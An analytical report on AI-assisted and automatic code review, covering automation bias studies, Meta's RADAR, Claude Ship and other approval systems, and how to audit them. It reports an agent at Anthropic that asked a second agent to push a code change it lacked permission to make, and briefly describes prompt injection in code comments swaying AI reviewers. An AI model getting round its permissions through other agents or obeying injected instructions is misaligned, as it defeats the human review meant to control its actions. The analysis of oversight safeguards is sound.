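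Managers can see some of this information too. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) announced figures that separate people who engage with Copilot's reviews from those who only receive them. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026) describes figures that let administrators compare the number of suggestions of each type with the number that developers applied. These figures can help a team turn off comments that nobody finds useful. But if managers make a high rate of applied suggestions a goal, developers have another reason to accept suggestions they doubt.

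Ratings, reasons and action rates cover only the comments that the tool posted, not the bugs it missed. GitHub tries to account for missed bugs by estimating recall from how much additional human review a pull request still needs, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). In one production test, running several reviews and combining them raised this estimate by 13.6 per cent. But if Ben stops looking for problems once Copilot has commented, he will add fewer comments, and Copilot's estimated recall will rise even though it finds no more bugs. To count the reusable voucher as a miss, the shop would have to discover the loss in its accounts and trace it back to Ana's pull request.

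## How reviewers' own judgement changes when a tool has spoken first

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error in a reviewer who reads a tool's findings before the code. The reviewer can accept a false finding, which is a commission error, or not look where the tool reported nothing, which is an omission error. The two need separate measurements, because a reviewer can check every finding carefully and still never look at the rest of the change.

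### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers who had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionals. They reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. Most were structural or documentation flaws. Others were bugs, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

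The researchers asked 29 developers to review three programs each: one without any aid, one starting from a review written by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but they told the developers it was automatic. When given a review, developers could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. Eighteen developers completed all three reviews, and the researchers compared 72 reviews in total, 24 from each condition.

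| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (mean) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually all |
| Different lines that drew a comment, over all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Developer's confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

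Developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues GPT-4 raised, so their final reviews were longer. But the additional issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted problems an average of 2.2 and the other issues GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6. Developers found no more of the planted problems when they started from GPT-4's review than when they started from scratch.

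GPT-4's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50 per cent. Developers therefore caught roughly one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed, while unaided developers caught half of all planted problems. This comparison is rough because it uses an average and a median, and the problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to spot.

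Developers who started from the same GPT-4 review also tended to comment on the same places, though each covered about as many lines as a developer working without it. For one program, three unaided developers found eight issues on lines that only one of them had mentioned. Three developers with GPT-4's review found three such issues. If Ana's shop required two approvals and both reviewers began with the tool's findings, the second reviewer would probably add less than the shop expected.

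The aided reviews took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even developers given the complete review had to read and understand its comments and check them against the code. They also added more than five issues of their own rather than simply accepting the review.

The experiment has several limits. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and developers reviewed each one whole instead of a change to a large codebase. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers gave it a one-sentence prompt. The sample was also small. In the regression, GPT-4's estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted problem was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from about halving those odds to about doubling them. If unaided developers find half the problems, those with GPT-4's help might find anywhere from a third to two thirds.

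Presentation also affects what reviewers notice when no AI is involved. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 participants reviewed code with or without comments from earlier reviewers. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. A tool's findings might likewise help reviewers find related bugs nearby, while drawing attention away from everything else.

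### Accepting wrong advice

Tufano and colleagues did not count how many of GPT-4's issues were false, so the 89 per cent does not show how often developers accepted a false one. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues planted wrong advice. They asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept proposed revisions to code, some of which were incorrect. Labelling a revision as the work of a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex and so harder to check.

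The closest evidence on security comes from people writing code, not reviewing it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted security repairs, summarises two such experiments. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an insecure hash function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' reliance on it. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. Reviewers might be more sceptical of advice about somebody else's code, but neither experiment tested that.

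### When a tool's help outweighs the lost attention

None of these experiments gave reviewers the findings of a model as strong as those of late 2026 and counted the bugs they missed. Simple arithmetic can at least show how the result depends on the tool. Let *r* be the tool's recall (in the approval threshold, the letter stood for the share of unflagged changes that are bad). Let *d* be the share of its true findings that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. As before, *h* is the chance that the reviewer catches a bug the tool missed. Together they catch this share of all bugs:

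*r* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*) × *h*

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 40 per cent of bugs. After reading the tool's findings, he dismisses one true finding in ten and catches only one in ten of the bugs the tool missed. With a tool that finds 30 per cent of bugs, the two together catch 27 + 7 = 34 per cent, which is worse than the reviewer alone. With a tool that finds 72 per cent, they catch 65 + 3 = 68 per cent. The tool helps only if it finds more than 37.5 per cent of bugs.

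The table also gives the result if the reviewer searched as effectively as before, so that *h* stayed at 40 per cent. This assumes that the bugs the tool misses are no harder for a person to find than other bugs.

| Tool's recall | Reviewer mostly stops looking (*h* = 10%) | Reviewer keeps looking (*h* = 40%) | Team acts on every true finding and nobody looks further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 55% | 30% |
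| 50% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 72% | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| 90% | 82% | 85% | 90% |

Overreliance is therefore a weak argument against giving reviewers a strong tool. With a tool that has 72 per cent recall, a reviewer who mostly stops looking still reports far more bugs than he would have found alone. GPT-4's 42 per cent recall in the experiment was close to the point where help and harm cancel out, which may be why Tufano and colleagues saw no difference in the number of planted problems reviewers found.

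A stronger tool also changes which of the reviewer's mistakes matters most. At 72 per cent recall, wrong dismissals lose about 7 percentage points and the reviewer's own search adds only about 3, so the pair catches fewer bugs than the team would by acting on every true finding. However, the formula leaves out false alarms, which somebody has to dismiss. Halving the rate of wrong dismissals would gain 3.6 points, while doubling *h* to 20 per cent would gain 2.8.

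An average recall can hide a loss on particular kinds of bugs. Suppose four fifths of a team's bugs are visible in the changed lines and the rest depend on rules written elsewhere. If the tool finds 82.5 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second, its overall recall is 72 per cent. If an unaided reviewer catches 40 per cent of each kind, the tool raises the share of bugs caught overall but lowers the share of the second kind caught to 34 per cent. The reusable voucher is a bug of the second kind, so Ben could become less likely to catch it even as the shop's code improved overall.

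These effects also complicate the earlier estimate of what a person adds to a strong tool. In the CRBugBench data from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, people caught a little over a third of the bugs that Opus 5 missed, but they had not seen Opus 5's findings. If reading the findings lowered that share, *h*, to 10 per cent, human review would look dispensable partly because the tool had made it less effective. In the example of a thousand changes, the limit for approval without a person would rise from about 180 reviews to about 650.

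Reviewers may also lose skill over the years. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' opinions from online discussions, rather than measurements, to build a theory that full automation deprives reviewers of the practice that makes them good, but that AI assistance can improve their skills. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code, which makes the theory's claim about full automation plausible.

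### A company that doubled its output

Field data show how human review changes when AI review becomes routine, though not always why. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. The company reached this target in the tenth month.

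Over the period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50 per cent.

The falling shares do not mean that people reviewed less. The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so if the starting dates are comparable, 21 per cent of the later total is about two thirds more pull requests than 39 per cent of the earlier one. The number of reviewers grew by half. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have done as much careful review as before, and the additional pull requests received a silent approval, an AI review or both.

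This suggests a shortage of time more than misplaced trust in AI comments, but the study cannot separate the two. Reviewers may have felt able to approve without commenting because an AI had already commented. Company policy also explains some of the decline, since late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues could estimate AI's effect on output by comparing developers who adopted it at different times. For review, they had only one company-wide trend, which they describe without claiming a cause.

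The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within two weeks of such a merge, the author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about as much, which suggests that authors were busier rather than that their code was worse.

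Both results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because neither compares pull requests that people reviewed with those they didn't. A reversal is also a crude sign of a bug. If Ana's shop discovered the reusable voucher in its accounts, it would probably write a new fix, perhaps months later and with someone other than Ana writing it, and neither measure would count that fix.

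AI review didn't shorten the queue for careful human review either. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge, compared with about 73 hours or more in 2026. The company sped up overall by sending fewer pull requests through substantive human review.

The 400 reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* also appear to have had a growing backlog. As their approvals rose and their comments fell, the median time before they reviewed an agent's pull request grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The study looked at code written by AI, so it does not isolate the effect of reading an AI's comments first.

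### Review rates in open AI research projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured human review in more than 2,000 public repositories of AI developers and of larger organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before they could detect any AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

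Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of merged pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with detected AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that the researchers call fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. Among repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40 per cent, so part of the drop came from a change in which repositories were active. The researchers did not check whether AI had written these accounts' code.

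By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on pull requests with detected AI use, and 46 per cent as many on the others, as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of declining attention. But the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as before, and the same number of comments spread over that much more code would reduce the rate per line to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. As at the company with the output target, the figures are close to what a fixed amount of human attention would produce.

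The data cannot show whether AI reviewers changed anyone's behaviour, because the researchers did not record whether a tool had commented before a person did. They found traces of AI in only 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study, but this is a minimum, so the group with no detected use must contain some AI-written code. Leading AI companies also do most of their work in private repositories, where habits may differ.

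### Remedies for overreliance

The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed offered no remedy for overreliance, but researchers have proposed several. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the tool's findings. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 40 per cent of bugs alone and then read the findings of a tool with 72 per cent recall would catch 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79 per cent, compared with 68 per cent if he read the findings first. This assumes that the tool is as good at finding the bugs he missed as the ones he caught.

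Nobody in their experiment worked in this order, so the gain is hypothetical. Working this way would also save no reviewing time, which would be hard to accept at a company where each reviewer's load has doubled. A reviewer who knows that a tool will check the code afterwards may also search less carefully.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. When the tool showed the patches to reviewers, reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the patches for reviewers but still showed them to code authors. An AI reviewer could present its findings the same way, so that code authors would fix bugs before reviewers read the code. But the trials measured time, not the number of bugs that people caught.

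Another proposal is to attach better evidence to each finding. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect reviewers. In May 2025, 34 participants, about half of them professional developers, judged nine small pull requests, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the recommendation | Trust, out of 5 |
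|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 67% | 3.4 |
| The recommendation and its reasons | 89% | 3.8 |
| The same, plus detailed explanations linked to lines of code | 77% | 4.0 |

Participants trusted the most detailed version most but followed it less often than the version with brief reasons (77 against 89 per cent). That difference could be chance, and the only clear difference in agreement was between brief reasons and none. A faulty shuffle also paired some pull requests with some conditions more often than others. Every written response that questioned the AI's reasoning came from people who had seen the detailed explanations, so the detail may have given them something to check and argue with.

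All the recommendations matched the project's actual decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Gao and colleagues suggest a follow-up that mixes in flawed recommendations. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise leaves the question of which evidence improves the review of AI-written pull requests to future research.

In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 55 per cent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 29 per cent for one written by a person. These answers are self-reported and may differ from how people review under a deadline.

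Evidence attached to a tool's findings can help a reviewer only with those findings. A failing test with a mistyped voucher would make it hard for Ben to dismiss the crash, and requiring proof of the negative-price alarm might show that it is false. Neither would lead him to the reusable voucher. A list of the files and requirements that the tool had not read might, but none of these studies tested such a list.

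A team could measure omission errors directly by planting bugs that its tool misses and counting how many its reviewers catch. It would need to plant quite a few for a precise estimate, because if reviewers caught three of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. The team would also have to make sure it never merged a planted bug. Tufano and colleagues used planted problems to measure developers' performance, but did not test whether regular planting makes people more vigilant. It might, if reviewers knew that any change could contain a planted bug.

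*Habituation at the Gate* proposes rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, but tests neither idea. A long run may also occur because a reviewer's colleagues write good code, so it is a reason to check but doesn't prove carelessness.

Bodkin and colleagues propose random audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That experiment did not involve code review, and nobody has yet piloted the audits.

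If a share *f* of work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, nine audits give a better than 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. When 5 per cent would fail, a 90 per cent chance takes 45 audits. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that many reviewers have stopped reading, but a poor way to catch rare bugs. In the thousand-change example, 1.5 per cent of the changes the tool did not flag were bad. A second reviewer would have to read about 150 unflagged changes, which would take 75 hours at half an hour each, for a 90 per cent chance that the sample contained even one bad change.

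## How AI reviewers are given the power to approve

Companies that let AI reviewers approve code mostly say they do so because people can't keep up with the changes AI agents help to write. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 per cent in a year, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. Anthropic's main codebase took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese summary of an account Anthropic published in October. Both companies now let software approve the changes they consider safest and leave the rest to people.

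### The steps to an automatic approval

A typical system first assigns each pull request to a risk tier, which determines who must approve it. Any pull request that changes a sensitive file goes to a person. For the remaining low-risk changes, an AI reviewer looks for problems while conventional tools run the tests and other fixed checks. If neither finds a serious problem, the system submits an approval that counts toward the requirements for merging. Any new code cancels the approval, so nobody can get harmless code approved and then add something else. The system logs the reasons for each approval, and people later check a sample.

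Suppose the online shop adopts such a system and lists its payments folder as sensitive. Ben has to approve Ana's voucher code if it is in that folder, but the system may treat the code as routine if it is in a promotions folder. In that case, the AI reviewer withholds approval at first, so Ana fixes the crash and adds a needless price check to silence the false alarm. The reviewer finds nothing more and approves the code, which merges with the voucher still reusable and without Ben seeing it.

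If a list of forbidden paths leaves out a folder that should be on it, the AI can approve changes there. A list of permitted paths is safer because changes to a folder that nobody considered go to a person. The commercial AI reviewer cubic offers both kinds of list, and its documentation, *Auto approval*, suggests that people always review files such as database migrations.

A limit on the size of a change is a poor substitute for these lists. *Review is the bottleneck now*, an account by the software company Rewind of its own system, gives the example of a twelve-line migration that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows. The migration could lock the table and take the product down. Rewind concludes that risk has almost nothing to do with the number of lines. This is true of the harm a mistake can do, but CRBugBench found that AI reviewers were less likely to spot a bug in a larger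 change. A size limit is therefore a sensible addition to the path rules, and Rewind sets one too.

Rewind also keeps the model from making the final decision. The model reports findings, and a small, tested program applies fixed rules to them. The same findings always lead to the same decision, although the model may report different findings on different runs.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta's system is called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). By the time of the May 2026 paper it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Its rules depend on who or what wrote the change.

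| Author of the change | Main conditions | Default risk limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes one fixed edit across the codebase | People have vetted the program | None | No |
| A program that uses AI to make such edits | People have vetted its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER, Meta's coding agent, following preset instructions | Those instructions have a clean record over 60 days | Safest 50% if on an approved list, otherwise safest 20% | Yes |
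| A person | Suitable role and experience, and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% | Yes |

Each set of RACER instructions covers one kind of task, such as removing unused code, and has its own record. To qualify, a set must have caused no production incidents in 60 days and had few of its changes reverted (undone after merging) or rejected by people. A daily cap, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes, limits the damage if a task with a good record starts to go wrong. Meta also permanently bars some instructions, including any with "test" in their name, to stop an agent from altering the tests unsupervised.

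People face a stricter limit than an AI agent, plausibly because an agent repeating one narrow task is more predictable than a person, whose changes can vary widely.

The limits refer to the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta ranks changes by this score, so a limit of 20 per cent admits only the 20 per cent of changes with the lowest scores. Departments can set their own limits, and one effectively switched the score off for changes by bots and relied on the AI review.

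The AI reviewer classifies each part of a change as a safe type, such as formatting or added tests, or a risky one, such as a logic error or a security flaw. It accepts the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. RADAR also excludes open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

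Approved changes written by bots wait for a set time before merging, and a person can still reject them during the delay. A human author whose change passes the checks can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, RADAR waives the later review.

### How far easy changes explain RADAR's results

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. But Meta chose those changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have done better than average under any kind of review.

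In the paper's example, the risk score flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have 0.6/0.1 = 6 times the average incident rate, and the rest have 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times the average. Sorting by score alone therefore produces about a 13-fold difference before any review. RADAR's limits are much stricter, and it also excludes sensitive code and unproven sources, so selection could explain most or perhaps all of the fifty-fold difference. The smaller difference in reverts fits this explanation, since Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents.

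The rates are also calculated over every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38 per cent it did not merge. If none of those led to a revert or an incident, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. Reverts would then be a little over half as common as elsewhere, and incidents about one thirty-first as common.

Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If they were right, *h* in the approval threshold (the chance that a person catches what the tool missed) is close to zero for these bugs, and skipping human review made no difference to them. Adams and colleagues do not explain how the experts reached that judgement.

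Meta has also relaxed one of its limits, from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent. RADAR now approves about 60 per cent of eligible changes, but the paper gives no earlier figure for comparison. It reports that safety did not suffer, based on the average for all 535,000 changes. That average can hide the risk of the newly admitted changes, which matters more for this decision. Suppose one in 2,000 changes from the safest quarter is reverted, and one in 500 from the next quarter. With equal numbers from each, the average is one in 800. That could still be a third of the rate elsewhere, even though the newly admitted changes are reverted four times as often as the old ones.

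A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Meta could send a random half of the changes that RADAR would approve to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. If one in 1,000 changes is reverted without human review, and human review would halve that rate, the trial would need about 94,000 changes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RADAR approves that many in about a week at its peak rate. People would have to review about 47,000 of them, which would be expensive, but a company of Meta's size could afford it. A cheaper but weaker test would compare changes just inside a risk limit with those just outside it, since their risk is nearly the same but only the first group can skip human review.

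RADAR seems to save time. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 per cent lower for changes handled by RADAR than for changes reviewed by people. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a duration cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long to close.

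### Copilot, Claude Ship and Cloudflare's reviewer

Few companies could build a system like RADAR, but since September 2026 any team on GitHub's paid Copilot plans has been able to try automatic approval. GitHub lets a company forbid Copilot's approvals everywhere or leave the choice to its departments and repositories. A repository's administrators can then list the paths where Copilot may approve changes. GitHub provides no risk score like Meta's, so the choice of paths matters more.

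GitHub's announcement also says that new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a person's. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that new commits cancel a person's approval only if a setting is on, so a team should check that it is on.

Anthropic has also moved toward letting AI approve code changes. In March 2026, it said that its review service would not approve pull requests. In November it launched Claude Ship, which combines that service with two new agents. One of them, PR Steward, repairs failing tests, resolves conflicts with other people's changes and responds to review comments, but cannot approve changes. After each repair it posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. The other agent, Claude Approvals, can approve changes, following a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in a file in the repository. If the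 team also turns on automatic merging, a change can go from proposal to merge without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

A policy in plain language is easy to write and can cover things that a list of paths cannot, such as "changes that affect what customers pay". That rule would have sent Ana's voucher to Ben whatever folder it was in. But a model has to interpret the policy each time, so the results are less predictable than with Rewind's fixed rules. Like REVIEW.md, the policy file needs protection from unapproved edits. Help Net Security reports that Claude Approvals starts working once a policy file is on the repository's default branch, the main line of code, so a team could require a person to approve any change to the file.

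Using separate agents to repair code and approve it prevents an agent from approving its own work. This helps only if the repairing agent can't get the approving agent to do what the repairing agent isn't allowed to do. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent at the company that investigates incidents. It could write documents, post messages and read logs, but not change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a repair. A required human review stopped the change. Anthropic concluded that limits on an agent have to cover its access to other agents.

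Cloudflare has built a code review system for its own use that approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine each change for matters such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is and posts a single review. By April 2026 the system had handled tens of thousands of changes. Cloudflare calls the system's accuracy impressive but gives no figures to support this.

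In this design, the coordinator's severity rating can determine whether the system blocks or approves a change. If one specialist found the reusable voucher and the coordinator rated it as minor, the bug could merge with an approval. People need a way to lift a wrong block and to stop a wrong approval. The second override is harder to use because nobody is waiting for it, whereas a developer whose change is wrongly blocked is waiting for the first.

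### Anthropic's internal risk tiers

Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose agents write about 90 per cent of its code, goes further than these products' default settings. One classifier reads each change and assigns it to a tier.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use, additions that a switch can turn off | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
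| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can send a change to a human reviewer even when the tier does not require one. The change must also pass its tests, and every finding from the AI bug and security reviews blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason. New behaviour normally reaches Anthropic's own staff before customers, and the team can switch much of it off without releasing a new version. Both safeguards reduce *E*, the cost of an escaped bug, which strengthens the case for approving such changes automatically.

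People still do a good deal of reviewing. Willison (2026), a developer who interviewed members of the team, reports that Claude Tag, an agent that works in the chat program Slack, merged 65 per cent of the team's product engineering pull requests in July, while people still reviewed critical changes by hand. Clinton adds that some codebases at Anthropic require human approval for every change. Anthropic logs the evidence and reasoning behind each automatic approval, and people examine a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

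If people check one in ten caching changes and one in a hundred documentation changes, each bad caching change they find represents about ten, and each bad documentation change about a hundred. Dividing the number of bad changes found by the number checked would therefore give the wrong rate for all changes.

One clean review may mean little. On one of the team's pull requests, an agent and the AI reviewer went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. About 59 per cent of the places the reviewer kept flagging were in code present since the first round, so it was mostly finding old bugs a few at a time. Approval after any earlier round would have let the remaining bugs through.

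The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65 to 78 per cent, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. These changes could mean that the reviewer now reports more bugs at once, which would be an improvement, or that it reports fewer bugs. The team tracks recall alongside the number of rounds to distinguish between the two, though @IT gives no recall figures.

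Anthropic does not yet have a circuit breaker that would automatically require more human approvals if reverts or incidents became more common. The engineers want one before they allow more merges without human involvement. Until then, someone has to notice a rise on a dashboard and decide to tighten the rules.

### Trials in observe-only mode

Vendors advise teams not to let an AI reviewer approve changes from the first day. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode (also called shadow mode), in which a tool reports what it would have decided without making the decision. Anthropic also warns that the tool may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. cubic has a similar mode that never submits a real approval.

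A trial of this kind can measure most of what the approval threshold depends on. People keep reviewing everything, so the team can count how often they find a serious bug in a change the tool would have approved. That share is *r* × *h*, the proportion of changes that are bad multiplied by the chance that a person notices. If reviewers find serious bugs in 4 of 500 such changes, the share is 0.8 per cent, and automatic approval is worthwhile as long as an escaped bug costs less than about 125 reviews. But four bugs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per cent, which puts the limit between about 50 and 450 reviews.

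The result is only as good as the human reviews. To limit automation bias, a team can hide the tool's verdicts until the reviewers have finished.

A trial also can't show how people will behave once approvals take effect. Authors who want to avoid a wait may split a risky change into parts that each qualify for automatic approval. Ana could put the voucher's database code in one pull request and the checkout code in another, and neither would show the whole feature. So the team would have to keep checking samples after the trial.

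Anthropic puts its own new AI reviewers through a stricter trial. They post comments for people to approve until they have earned enough trust, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. These attempts matter because a normal month may contain no attacks. Trials also cost money, because Anthropic charges for any code review that a Claude Approvals policy relies on, even in observe-only mode.

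### What merge and revert figures leave out

Anthropic says that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 per cent, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). That is a good result for twice as many merges, but the figures cover all of the team's pull requests, not just those that software approved. Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process. The models also changed during this period, and smaller pull requests could lower the revert rate without any improvement in the code.

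Reverts are a particularly incomplete measure for this team because it can deal with a faulty change without reverting it. If a new feature causes problems, an engineer may switch it off and leave its code in place. An agent can also write a fix so quickly that nobody bothers to undo the original change.

The revert rate can therefore be low even when many bugs escape. In the earlier example of a thousand changes, the tool flagged nothing in 907, of which 14 contained a serious bug. If two of those 14 were reverted, the revert rate would be 0.2 per cent, although 1.5 per cent of the 907 changes contained a serious bug. Automatic approval may itself lower the revert rate, since people who have never read a change are less likely to trace a later problem to it.

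Clinton reports that the automated checks Anthropic now uses would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This is a useful improvement on whatever checks were in place at the time, but the current checks would still miss about two thirds of those bugs. The figure therefore supports adding an AI reviewer to human review more than it supports replacing people.

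Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that approves 19 per cent of its pull requests automatically. Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 per cent. But 81 per cent of pull requests were not approved automatically, and better tests or faster recovery could have reduced the downtime. If the automatically approved changes were mostly safe, they may have had little effect on downtime. These figures make it unlikely that limited automatic approval was a disaster at either company, but they do not show what human reviewers would have caught.

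### Attacks on approval rules

Automatic approval caused trouble before AI reviewers existed. In 2021 a security researcher found a way to get a change merged into Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs, without the human review it should have had. The project's automatic approval rule was meant only for simple, routine updates, but the program that enforced it could misread what a change contained.

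An attacker can get bad changes approved more often than a system's average error rate. If a tool wrongly approves one bad change in a hundred, an honest author will rarely benefit, but an attacker can study the rules, try several versions and submit the one that works. The bug rate in ordinary pull requests is therefore a poor measure of how well a system resists attack.

RADAR reduces this risk by excluding open-source code. By default, cubic reviews pull requests from outside contributors to public repositories but does not approve them automatically. However, it treats bots the team has enabled as trusted authors, so an attacker who took over one would bypass that restriction, but not the team's other rules.

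Unlike a fixed rule, an AI reviewer can be swayed by instructions that an attacker writes in a code comment or the description of a change. This attack is called prompt injection. Running several AI reviewers offers limited protection if they all read the same text. Fixed rules on who may submit changes and which files need human review are harder to bypass with such instructions.

### Shared blind spots

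The strongest objection to automatic approval is that AI models increasingly review code that AI models wrote. If a model reviews its own code, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also lead the model to approve it. A team could then wrongly treat several clean reviews as independent opinions.

Suppose an AI agent's code contains 100 bugs, including 10 of a kind that its underlying model never detects, and each review by the same model finds 80 per cent of the others. The first review finds 72 bugs. The second finds about 14 of the remaining 28, or 51 per cent, because 10 of those are bugs the model cannot detect. The third finds about 3 of the remaining 14, or 21 per cent. Many agents already have their work reviewed before they open a pull request, so a reviewer's recall on ordinary code may greatly exceed its recall on the bugs that remain in the pull request.

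The tests described earlier give some evidence of such blind spots. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested missed the same 23 security flaws, and every model that reviewed the faulty Selenium change in CRBugBench accepted the author's mistaken account of it. But neither result isolates the effect of a model reviewing its own code.

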